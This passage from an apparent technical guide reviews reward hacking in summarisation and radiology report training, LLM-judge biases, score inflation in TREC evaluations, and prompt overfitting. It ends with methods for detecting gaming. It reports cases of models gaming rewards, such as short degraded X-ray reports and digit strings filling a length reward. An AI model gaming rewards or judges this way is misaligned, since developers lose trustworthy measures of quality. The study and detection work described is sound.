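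One of their examples also contains a swapped name. The article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg all season. The ROUGE-trained model wrote that Button had "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", followed by fragments such as "In 11 races". This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

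The mixed model's summary of the same article is easier to read, but it calls Button a team-mate in races he did not share with anyone in the story. The raters judged how well written each summary was and how well it captured the important parts of the article, but not whether it was true. The mixed loss therefore improved readability, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

Mixing the reward with a likelihood term became standard practice. *RewardsOfSum* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2021) used ROUGE-L to train PEGASUS, a much stronger pretrained summariser, on nine datasets, and kept a likelihood term throughout. ROUGE rose on most of them, usually by a point or so. This confirms that the training improved the metric it optimised, as Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only run had also done.

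### Learning the reward from ratings

ROUGE can still rank summarisation systems reasonably well when averaged over many articles. Using it as a reward is harder, because training depends on identifying which of several summaries of the *same* article is better. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one human summary and four from automatic systems, and five people had rated each summary's overall quality.

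The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five summaries for its article. Only 39 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good met that standard.

They then trained a reward model on the ratings. It reads the article and the summary, needs no reference, and produces a score r. For two summaries i and j of one article, training pushes the scores to predict which one people preferred:

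$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

The correlation with human ratings rose to 0.51, and the share of good summaries correctly identified rose to 56 per cent. This is a clear improvement on ROUGE, but a summariser could still find many outputs that the reward model overrates.

To test their learned reward in training, Böhm and colleagues took a system that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them, and used their reward instead of ROUGE to train the selecting step. ROUGE-L fell from 38.5 to 37.5, but the average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.75 to 2.20. People preferred the new summaries for 75 per cent of articles and the old ones for 15 per cent. The test covered only 20 articles with three raters, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the difference came from repetition, as six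 of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two with the learned reward.

Summaries still got facts wrong. One article said that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather turned up late for a workout, but a summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. Böhm and colleagues don't say which reward produced that summary. Both systems used the same rewriting step, so changing the reward for selection may not have been able to prevent the error.

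OpenAI compared the two kinds of target again in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by sampling many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a lower level of human preference, than selecting by a reward model trained on people's choices. Enough optimisation against the reward model made summaries worse too.

### Asking questions of a summary

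A reward can test for particular facts instead of predicting an overall rating. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) describe a method that blanks out each named entity in the reference summary, one at a time, and has a question-answering model fill the gap after reading the generated summary. The score is either the word overlap between the model's answers and the missing entities or the probability the model assigns to the correct answers. They also drew questions from the source article, which removes the need for a reference summary.

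On Paulus and colleagues' rated summaries, the probability version with questions from the article correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. Scialom and colleagues report that training on such scores improved results in both automatic and human evaluations over systems that used ROUGE as the reward.

However, blanking one name at a time can miss a reversal of who did what. The questions for "Acme bought Brill" are "____ bought Brill" and "Acme bought ____". A model that has just read "Brill bought Acme" may well answer both correctly, because each question leaves only one other company to choose.

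*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2020) closed this loophole by blanking both names at once and offering four answers. For "____ increases ____", the right answer is "Federal Reserve, interest rates". One wrong answer swaps the two, and the other two each replace one of them with something else from the article. The reward is the average probability of the right answer, added to ROUGE with a weight of 0.05. In the takeover example, the model would have to choose between "Acme, Brill" and "Brill, Acme", and the reversed summary supports the wrong choice.

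Three people checked summaries of 100 New York Times articles for errors. The table gives the share of summaries with each kind.

| Summaries | Wrong or missing subject, object or clause | Missing or wrong context | Content not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE reward | 22% | 26% | 9% |
| ROUGE and cloze reward, with graph | 9% | 14% | 23% |
| Written by people | 10% | 10% | 21% |

The new system made far fewer errors like the Acme and Brill one, but it added unsupported content more than twice as often. This fits the reward, since a summary can answer every question and still include unsupported content. Huang and colleagues found that summaries with invented content even tended to score slightly higher on both ROUGE and the cloze test. The human summaries had almost as many such additions, often harmless background knowledge such as "Massachusetts" for an article about Boston.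 A model trained on them will learn to add content too.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the cloze reward, because the new system also read a graph of the article's entities and relations, and the comparison system did not. Only the automatic scores isolate the effect of the cloze reward, which raised ROUGE-1 on the New York Times articles from 50.47 to 51.29.

### Copying and saying little

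Entailment rewards target accuracy by using a classifier to judge whether the summary follows logically from a text known to be right, such as the article or the reference. The classifier rejects "Brill bought Acme" and invented background, but it accepts "There was a takeover" and any sentence copied from the article. According to Böhm and colleagues, a 2018 system by Pasunuru and Bansal combined an entailment reward with one for important phrases and set new ROUGE records, without any human evaluation.

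The next table shows how each reward would score three bad summaries if the models involved read them correctly. The article being summarized is a full report of Acme's purchase of Brill.

| Reward | "Brill bought Acme" | A copy of the whole article | "There was a takeover" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | High | Low | Low |
| Names mentioned | High | High | Low |
| Questions with one blank | Often high | High | Low |
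| Questions with both names blank | Low | High | Low |
| Entailment by the article | Low | High | High |

Copying is a serious weakness of any reward for coverage. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for the memory of an AI agent, hides parts of the agent's history and asks a second model to reconstruct them from the summary. A judge scores each reconstruction for precision and recall, and Q is their sum, averaged over the hidden parts. Because the best way to maximise Q may be to keep nearly everything, the reward subtracts a penalty for length:

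$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here |S| is the summary's length and L_max the maximum length. Suppose a full copy gets the maximum Q of 2, and a good summary a tenth as long gets 1.4. The copy earns the higher reward unless λ exceeds about 0.67. Because *SUMONE* uses ordinary GRPO, λ also cancels, as a format weight does, when all the summaries in a group are equally good for reconstruction, and training then favours the shortest one.

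A summary can also leave out information that does little to raise the reward. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a component that condenses several sources of information about a person into one text. When the reward was the log-probability that another model assigned to the correct label given the text, the component wrote mostly about the person's recent activities and included little from the other sources. The activities largely determined the prediction, and everything else changed it only slightly. The omission is a fault if the text is supposed to describe the person in general, but not if it is used only for that prediction.

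Even full coverage doesn't guarantee a summary that people like. Böhm and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Arumae and Liu that was trained with question-answering rewards. People could answer the questions with high accuracy from its summaries, but they did not rate those summaries above the ones from the best system trained without such rewards.

Current methods tend to combine several of these signals. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards length and topic overlap, measured as an F1 score. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) combines ROUGE, the similarity score BERTScore, length and a reward model that scores outputs against stated principles. It then evaluates faithfulness and human preference separately. This separate evaluation is more useful to copy than the mix of rewards, because a higher score on any of the four rewards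 would be weak evidence of better summaries.

### Entity rewards for X-ray reports

The best recent tests of entity rewards come from radiology, where models write reports on chest X-rays. The usual entity score is RadGraph F1. A program extracts the clinical entities and their relations from the generated report and the reference, then compares the two sets. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses the mean of three versions of this score as one of its rewards. The simple version matches entities by text and label. The partial version also checks whether an entity has a relation to another entity, and the complete version checks the type of relation and which entity it points to.

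Suppose the reference has an opacity in the left lung and a nodule in the right, and the generated report swaps them. In a simplified graph with four entities, the simple and partial scores are both 1. The complete score is 0.5, because only the two lungs still match. The mean of the three scores is still 0.83.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four rewards. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore and other measures, and matches expert judgments more closely than its parts do. GLEU, like ROUGE, measures overlapping word sequences. The CheXbert micro and macro columns show how the reports compare on 14 kinds of observation, with the macro version giving rare ones as much weight as common ones. The GREEN column comes from a language-model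 judge that counts correct findings and clinically significant errors, and no run used it as a reward.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert micro | CheXbert macro | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
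| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |

The entity reward cut the reports to less than half their length and made them worse on every measure of clinical content except RadGraph F1, the metric it was based on. Gundersen and colleagues call this a strong sign of reward hacking, and it also meets the strict definition, since the model ended up worse than it started. The other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 by much more, probably because the entity reward used the complete version of the metric and the table reports the partial one. The score used in training may have risen further than the table shows.

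An F1 reward gives a model some reason to leave findings out. If a report has a score of F, adding another item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching the reference is more than F/2. At a score of 0.5 the threshold is 25 per cent, so including a possible fracture with a 20 per cent chance of matching lowers the expected score, however serious the fracture would be. The sharper fall in the macro score is consistent with reports losing rarer findings. But at scores near 0.2 the threshold is only about 10 per cent, so this incentive can't fully explain such short reports.

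The same entity score was useful as one part of RadCliQ. With RadCliQ as the reward, GREEN rose by 3.6 points even though the reports got shorter and GREEN tends to favour long ones. This preference may explain some of the lead that BERTScore and GLEU have on GREEN. All the measures are automatic, so the study doesn't show whether radiologists would find the new reports safer.

Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) give an example in *REVA-PO* of how badly RadGraph F1 can rank two reports. The reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones, with no effusion or pneumonia. A readable report that conveys much the same scores 0.500, while a jumble that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues in the same way scores 0.750. They use the jumble to illustrate what can score well, and don't say that a trained model wrote it.

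Guo and colleagues' own RadGraph-trained model did not collapse. Its diagnosis score, an F1 score over 14 categories that measures how well its reports agree with the reference diagnoses, rose slightly from 0.474 to 0.480. When the reward was BLEU-4, which counts overlapping sequences of up to four words, the diagnosis score rose to 0.506. When the reward was the diagnosis score, training collapsed early every time. They attribute this to how widely the score varied among reports on the same X-ray.

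Their training method may explain why the entity reward did less harm here. It penalises drift from the original model several times more strongly than Gundersen and colleagues did. Every three passes through the data, it also returns to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which is based mostly on text overlap. If the RadGraph run also used these safeguards, the training process would have reset a model that began to write fragments.

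In both studies, rewarding plain word overlap improved the clinical scores more than rewarding entities did, the opposite of what Paulus and colleagues' results might suggest. X-ray reports use a small stock of standard phrases, so a report that matches the reference's wording usually matches its findings. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and the diagnosis score agreed 76 per cent of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average. News articles allow many more ways of saying the same thing, and the models of 2017 were much worse at writing grammatical sentences. Before choosing an overlap reward for another kind of text, a developer could measure the agreement between the two kinds of score on a few hundred outputs.

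### Twenty characters

Length is the easiest property of a summary to reward, and *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* reports what happened when it was the only one. The aim was to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The whole reward was

$$R = -\,|20 - \text{number of characters}|$$

so the best possible score is 0, and every character above or below 20 costs a point. If the post were about the Duarte affair, "Ana Duarte resigned." would earn 0, and so would "Paul Lindqvist quit." or 20 spaces.

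The model found none of these. After less than 1 per cent of one pass through the dataset, it was answering every post with random numbers up to the 256-token output limit. All eight rollouts in each group then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model still affected training, and it did not bring back the summaries.

The way the model's text is divided into tokens can explain why it used numbers to shorten its outputs. Qwen models use one token for each digit, while a token of ordinary English averages about four characters. An output that reaches the token limit is therefore about 1,000 characters long if it is prose and 256 if it is digits, which gives rewards of roughly −1,000 and −236. If most early rollouts reached the limit, those with more digits would have had positive advantages, and training would have moved the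 model towards digits without it ever producing a short answer.

On this reading, the run is only partly a case of gaming. The model raised its score in a way nobody wanted, but it didn't find the best strategy, which was to write any 20 characters. Its score of −236 was very poor, and a two-word reply would have easily beaten it.

The write-up suggests several remedies, including a larger model, a better prompt, a stronger drift penalty and a lower output limit. The lower limit would help the model discover short outputs, but with a limit of 20 tokens, 20 digits would earn the maximum. The write-up also suggests having a language model penalise incoherent text. That would catch the digits, but "Paul Lindqvist quit." is coherent, and the judge would need the post to detect that it was false.

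## Tuning a pipeline to an automatic judge

Most of the rewards described so far changed a model's parameters, but a developer can also optimise against a score without training a model. In best-of-n selection with n = 8, the news summariser would write eight summaries of each article, and the pipeline would pass on the one that a second language model, acting as judge, scores highest. The developer could also try twenty prompts and keep the one with the best average score, or delete every sentence that the judge rejects. In each case the pipeline produces what the judge scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, best-of-n selection made the summaries worse when n was large enough.

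### What selection does to a score

The judge's score for a summary is s = q + e, where q is the summary's quality and e is the judge's error. If q and e are independent and normally distributed across summaries, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of eight summaries will score about 2.0 points above average. Half of that gain is higher quality and half is error, because picking the highest score also favors summaries that the judge overrates.

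A second judge with unrelated errors would, on average, measure the true gain of 1.0. Rerunning the first judge would give 2.0 again, because it tends to make the same errors on the same text. So a judge that helped choose the outputs can't also measure how good they are.

A pipeline can raise its score by deleting the citations that the judge rejects. If a report has 100 citations, of which 60 support their sentences, and the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction, it accepts 54 good citations and 4 bad ones, a score of 0.58. Once the pipeline deletes the other 42, the judge will accept all 58 that remain, including the 4 bad ones, and the score will rise to 1.

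| Judge's error rate | Score before filtering | Score after | True support before | True support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Filtering outputs with an automatic judge is useful if the judge is accurate. But when the same judge scores the outputs that pass the filter, the score is perfect even if its verdicts are random, as long as it repeats them.

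### Re-ranking search results with the judge

The best evidence on real systems comes from TREC, a series of shared evaluations of search technology in which human assessors judge the results. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared its grades with human ones on 75 systems from TREC 2024 and concluded that it could replace the assessors. The two rankings of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. (Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.)

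In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) tested what would happen if developers built UMBRELA into their systems. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then compared the ranking of systems based on those grades with the ranking based on human judgments.

| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, re-ranked results |
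|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The 0.89 figure covers all 75 systems, including some weak ones that are easy to rank, so the like-for-like fall is from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, agreement was already poor before re-ranking. Re-ranking also makes systems more alike and therefore harder to rank, so some of the fall may not be due to bias. The human ranking was noisy because assessors had judged only 27 queries.

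After re-ranking, twelve systems had inflated scores above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

Yet re-ranking also consistently improved results as measured by the human labels. In one real submission to the track, a team re-ranked a baseline with a similar prompt, which moved it from 9th to 4th place with the human assessors and from 7th to 3rd with UMBRELA. The same team built another entry to exploit the automatic evaluation, pooling results from 15 runs and having GPT-4o grade and compare them. That entry came 5th with UMBRELA but 28th with the assessors. A developer who saw only UMBRELA's rankings could not have told which of the two entries the assessors had ranked much lower.

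### Crucible and the leaked exam

Reports with citations need a different kind of evaluation, usually based on nuggets. A nugget is a key fact that a good report should contain, often written as a question with its answer. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a report writer could gain from knowing how the judge works. The study used 19 report requests from TREC's NeuCLIR track, with a collection of ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, assessors had read the relevant documents and written about 10 to 20 nuggets without help from a language model.

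The judge, AutoArgue, uses Llama-3.3-70B to check whether each sentence of a report answers one of these human-written nuggets and whether the cited document supports the sentence. The report writer, Crucible, uses the same model and works in four steps:

1. It generates its own nuggets from documents on the topic.
2. It retrieves documents that might answer them.
3. It finds passages that answer each nugget and condenses each passage into one sentence.
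4. It keeps the sentences with the highest confidence, up to 1, 5 or 20 per nugget for a short, medium or long report, and cites the source of each.

Crucible can cover the assessors' nuggets without seeing them. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it generated a question about how many cases Bayer had lost. The resulting sentence also said what the lawsuits alleged, which answered one of the assessors' questions. In another case, Crucible generated the same question as the assessors, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson.

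Dietz and colleagues then gave Crucible two unfair advantages. In the first probe, they filtered Crucible's sentences with AutoArgue's prompts. A citation filter removed unsupported citations, and coverage filters removed any sentence or extracted passage that did not answer one of Crucible's own nuggets. In the table, nugget density is the number of assessors' nuggets covered per sentence.

| Measure and report length | No filter | Citation filter | Sentence coverage filter | Passage coverage filter |
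|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation support, short | 0.902 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.961 |
| Citation support, medium | 0.845 | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Citation support, long | 0.810 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Nugget density, short | 0.448 | 0.460 | 0.461 | 0.457 |
| Nugget density, medium | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Nugget density, long | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.051 |

The filters helped most on long reports, which contain more weak sentences to remove. Density in long reports rose by 70 per cent, though the absolute gain was small, from 0.030 to 0.051.

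The filters had few sentences to remove from the base version's output here, and a bug had left the system message out of the extraction prompt. With the bug fixed and a larger set of documents, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Checking support and coverage with AutoArgue's prompts raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932, while the share of the assessors' nuggets covered fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.562. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how many sentences the judge would otherwise have rejected.

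The second probe replaced Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' own, as if Crucible had guessed every one. Nugget recall, the share of the assessors' nuggets covered, rose by 42 to 65 per cent. The share of sentences containing at least one of those nuggets rose by 21 to 25 per cent. As expected, citation support did not improve, because knowing the questions doesn't make a source support an answer.

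Dietz and colleagues consider this second leak the more serious threat. The resulting reports may well be better, because they answer more of the questions that assessors thought important. But the score no longer measures whether Crucible can identify the important questions on its own, as it must for a user with a new request.

Crucible scored 78 to 417 per cent higher than GINGER, another nugget-based system, which other researchers had designed for a different evaluation. This is weak evidence about the effect of insider knowledge, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

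#### What the automatic scores leave open

All these scores come from AutoArgue, so they do not measure how much of each gain a reader would notice. In the only human check, the research team compared two reports on one request, one from the base version and one written with both advantages. The team was split on which contained more relevant facts. One member trusted the citations in the second report more, which suggests that the filter made some real improvement.

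*HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, by Dietz, Li and colleagues, gives better evidence from later TREC entries. The team entered three similar filtered versions of Crucible in both the RAGTIME and RAG tracks. AutoArgue checked the citations in RAGTIME with the same prompt that Crucible used as a filter, while people checked them in RAG.

| Version of Crucible | Citation support, AutoArgue (RAGTIME) | Citation support, people (RAG) |
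|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in extraction prompt, citation filter | 0.922 | 0.585 |
| The same with a coverage filter | 0.912 | 0.686 |
| Question only in extraction prompt, both filters | 0.921 | 0.798 |
| Median entry in the track | 0.772 | 0.618 |

AutoArgue scored the three versions almost identically, but human scores differed by up to 21 points. The version AutoArgue scored highest was below the median when people judged it. The coin-toss table predicts this, since filtering removes most of the differences that the judge can detect. The team suspects that showing the model the expected answer leads it to write sentences that fit the answer better than they fit the source.

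The two tracks used different requests and documents, so the table can't separate the judge's error from the difficulty of the task. Nor did people check the citations of any unfiltered version. On RAGTIME the unfiltered version scored 0.778, so the filter clearly raised the automatic score, but its effect on the human score is unknown. (*Insider Knowledge* gives higher RAGTIME figures, 0.83 without the filter and 0.99 with it.)

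### Judges that prefer a format

Some of a judge's errors are easy to predict. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took responses with a feature such as bold text and made copies without it. They had seven judges and reward models choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. The table shows results for five of the seven.

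| Judge or reward model | Bold preferred (%) | List preferred (%) | Link preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 27 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50 | 58 |

People also like bold text and lists, so a judge's preference for them isn't always a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually preferred them more strongly than people did, and in some of their examples bold text led it to choose the response with worse content.

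Best-of-n selection makes the features a judge prefers more common in the output. If half of a component's summaries contain bold text and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of each pair, about 70 per cent of the chosen summaries will contain it, even if all the summaries are equally good. Adding a reward model to a constraint reward to protect quality, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, may introduce a similar preference.

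A reward model can acquire a format bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 preference pairs, none of which contained lists, and it chose the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. Adding about 500 pairs, or 0.7 per cent, in which only the preferred response had a list raised that figure to 77.5 per cent. The same proportion of bold examples raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

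Zhang and colleagues report that both best-of-n selection and training exploit these biases. They tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the offline version, the reward model ranked five samples per prompt once, and the language model trained on the best and worst. In the iterative version, the updated language model wrote new responses, which the reward model ranked for further training. With the same number of queries to the reward model, iterative DPO produced noticeably more bold text and lists than offline DPO, because each round began with responses that already leaned towards those formats.

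Deleting every formatted example from the reward model's training data removed 57 per cent of the pairs, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality output and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold from 89.0 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53.0 per cent. Accuracy on the difficult comparisons was 72.8 per cent. The developer has to specify the format in advance, so the method can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

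### Prompts tuned to a metric

An automatic prompt optimiser runs a prompt on some examples, scores the outputs, has a language model rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that score best. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes tuning prompts for each model as common practice in industry, and argues that evaluations should therefore do the same. Such tuning makes a benchmark more realistic, but it can also fit the prompts to the benchmark.

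The winning prompt's test score can overstate its accuracy even if the scoring is flawless. Suppose a developer tests twenty prompts on 50 examples each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70 per cent. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best will score about 82 per cent on average, but it should score only about 70 per cent on 50 new examples. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists symptoms of overfitting to a fixed test set, including high test scores with poor results in production, and failures when someone rewords a test case. It recommends a validation set that plays no part in any decision about the prompt.

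New examples don't help if the metric is wrong, because it will be wrong on those too. *PrefPO* (2026) uses the term prompt hacking for optimised prompts that game the evaluation criteria. Its two examples come from a difficult set of checkable writing constraints: one prompt manipulates a numerical constraint, and the other restricts vocabulary too much. Both made responses worse in ways the target metric did not capture. For instance, if a checker requires a summary of under 100 words, an optimiser could write a prompt that asks for fewer than 20. Summaries of new articles would pass the check as easily as summaries of old ones, and would contain just as little information.

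A critic's error can also end up in the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, in which "unknown" is sometimes the right answer. A language model acting as critic marked a correct "unknown" wrong, and its feedback pushed the optimiser towards a prompt that in effect banned that answer.

When the optimiser instead received feedback based on the reference answers, it had to allow "unknown", and the prompt described the puzzles more accurately. But test performance fell because the model began to stop early and answer "unknown" too often. Banning "unknown" was wrong for the puzzles but raised the score, since the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. The prompt with the ban would still be worse for a component that must report when the evidence is insufficient, and average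 accuracy would hide this.

A stronger test changes the task as well as the examples. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for eight models on chess puzzles with six optimisers, then tested the chosen prompts on held-out puzzles, on other models and in actual play. A prompt that fits only the quirks of the puzzles should do worse in a game.

### Keeping a measure independent

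In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the test material secret. They suggest sharing test collections through platforms that run blinded evaluations, so that developers receive scores without seeing the nuggets or the judge's prompts. This secrecy makes disputed scores harder for outsiders to check. Inside a company, it also means that the people who tune the pipeline can't write the test.

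Keeping nuggets secret doesn't stop a language model from guessing them, as the Dewayne Johnson question showed. Nuggets written by another language model are probably easier to guess. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues note in *Too Many Questions* that developers typically build nugget banks from a mixture of human input and generated text.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that having people review a model's proposed judgments is not enough, because reviewers tend to approve whatever they are shown. When people score long reports unaided, they tire and their standards drift. In Dietz's prototype tool, an expert first marks the important information. A language model then turns the expert's notes into consistently worded nuggets and looks for them in each report. This method takes expert time for every new topic. It also leaves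 the matching to a model, so a pipeline that filters its output with the matching prompt could still inflate its score.

Using a different judge for the final test is cheaper, but only works if the second judge has different faults. Of the seven judges that Zhang and colleagues tested, six, including GPT-4 Turbo, preferred bold text at least 77 per cent of the time. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with any of the other five would not reveal that a pipeline had learned to put everything in bold. Language models also tend to favour text that resembles their own. In *Knowing When we Know the RAG System Works*, Dietz sees no clean fix for this or for two other problems with such judges.

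When two judges disagree, the developer still has to find out why. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, entered a judge that differed from AutoArgue in its nuggets, grading scale and underlying model. Its ranking of systems correlated with the official one at a tau of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that ranked reports by length. Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with gaming, because the official score also depends on citations, which the new judge did not check. For their report-writing entry, Dietz and Yang removed Crucible's verification step to avoid circularity between filtering and evaluation. That makes sense in a competition, but a developer with a product would do better to keep a filter that helps and stop using the filter's judge to measure the result.

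Having people check a sample gives the most trustworthy answer but takes the most work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in citation support from 70 to 80 per cent, a developer needs about 290 citations from each version. At three minutes a citation, checking both sets takes 29 hours, and more citations are needed if those in the same report tend to share the same faults. Few teams could do this for every prompt they try, but they can use the automatic judge to narrow the candidates to two, then have people compare those without knowing which is which.

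## Detecting gaming and choosing a repair

A developer who suspects that a component is gaming its reward can learn a lot before paying people to check its outputs. The steps below start with the cheapest. All of them need a fixed set of test inputs and a copy of the model from before training, because a fault the model already had needs a different repair from one it learned during training.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
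|---|---|---|
| 1. Log each part of the reward separately | An easy part, such as format, supplying most of a rising total | Gaming within a single part |
| 2. Track a held-out measure, output length and tool use | Reward that rises while quality stands still or falls | Any fault that the held-out measure shares with the reward |
| 3. Read the highest-scoring outputs | Empty answers, repetition, lists of guesses | Fluent errors, unless the reader also has the source |
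| 4. Change what should matter | Answers from memory, ignored evidence | Shortcuts that follow the input, such as copying the first name in an article |
| 5. Change only the surface | Answers that depend on particular names, wording or layout | Shortcuts that work with any names or wording |

### Log each part of the reward

One run in the GSM8K testbed, the small experiment that compared format and correctness rewards, gave a reward only when the correct number appeared inside answer tags. The average reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the tag rate rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The share of tagged answers that were correct (the reward divided by the tag rate) rose from 24 to 30 per cent. If that share had stayed at 24 per cent, the extra tags alone would have raised the reward to 0.213, so about two-thirds of the gain did not require better mathematics. Because this run had no separate reward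 for tags, a developer who logged only the reward terms would have missed the effect of the extra tags.

In GRPO, each part of the reward affects training only where it varies within a group. The log should therefore record each part's standard deviation within groups as well as its average. It should also record the share of groups with no correct rollout.

These logs can't reveal a fault within one part of the reward. For the summary that says Paul Lindqvist resigned, when Ana Duarte did, they would show full marks for both the JSON and the names.

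### Track a held-out measure, length and tool use

A developer could test the summariser on 500 held-out articles for which people have recorded who did what. Those who tune the summariser should not see these answers, for the same reason that evaluators keep nuggets secret. The test should also use a different kind of check from the reward. If the developer scores summaries of new articles with the old name checker, a summary that reverses who did what will pass again.

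Output length and tool calls are easy to record. Outputs shrank sharply in both Goldstein and colleagues' constraint-only run and Gundersen and colleagues' run with the entity reward. For a search agent, the useful measures are searches per question, the share of rollouts that reach an answer, and the share of searches that return nothing. A sharp change is a reason to read the outputs, but it doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong. Jayadas and colleagues' small agents, for example, halved their tool calls while their answers improved.

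#### How many questions to use

A small test set can hide a real decline or suggest one that isn't there. If a component answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when p is 0.5:

| Questions | Margin at 50 per cent accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 |
| 50 | ±13.9 |
| 100 | ±9.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 |
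| 2,000 | ±2.2 |

With 36 questions, a component that scores 50 per cent could plausibly have a true accuracy from 34 to 66 per cent. Many effects that a developer wants to detect are smaller than this uncertainty.

The margin on a difference between two scores is wider still, at ±6.2 points for two separate sets of 500 questions. Using the same questions for both checkpoints usually narrows it a lot. Suppose accuracy falls from 50 to 46 per cent because 40 right answers become wrong and 20 wrong answers become right. The margin is then about ±3.0 points, so a fall of 4 points is unlikely to be chance.

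These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They don't measure how much the results could change in a second training run, and adding questions doesn't make up for having only one run.

#### Which extractor to trust

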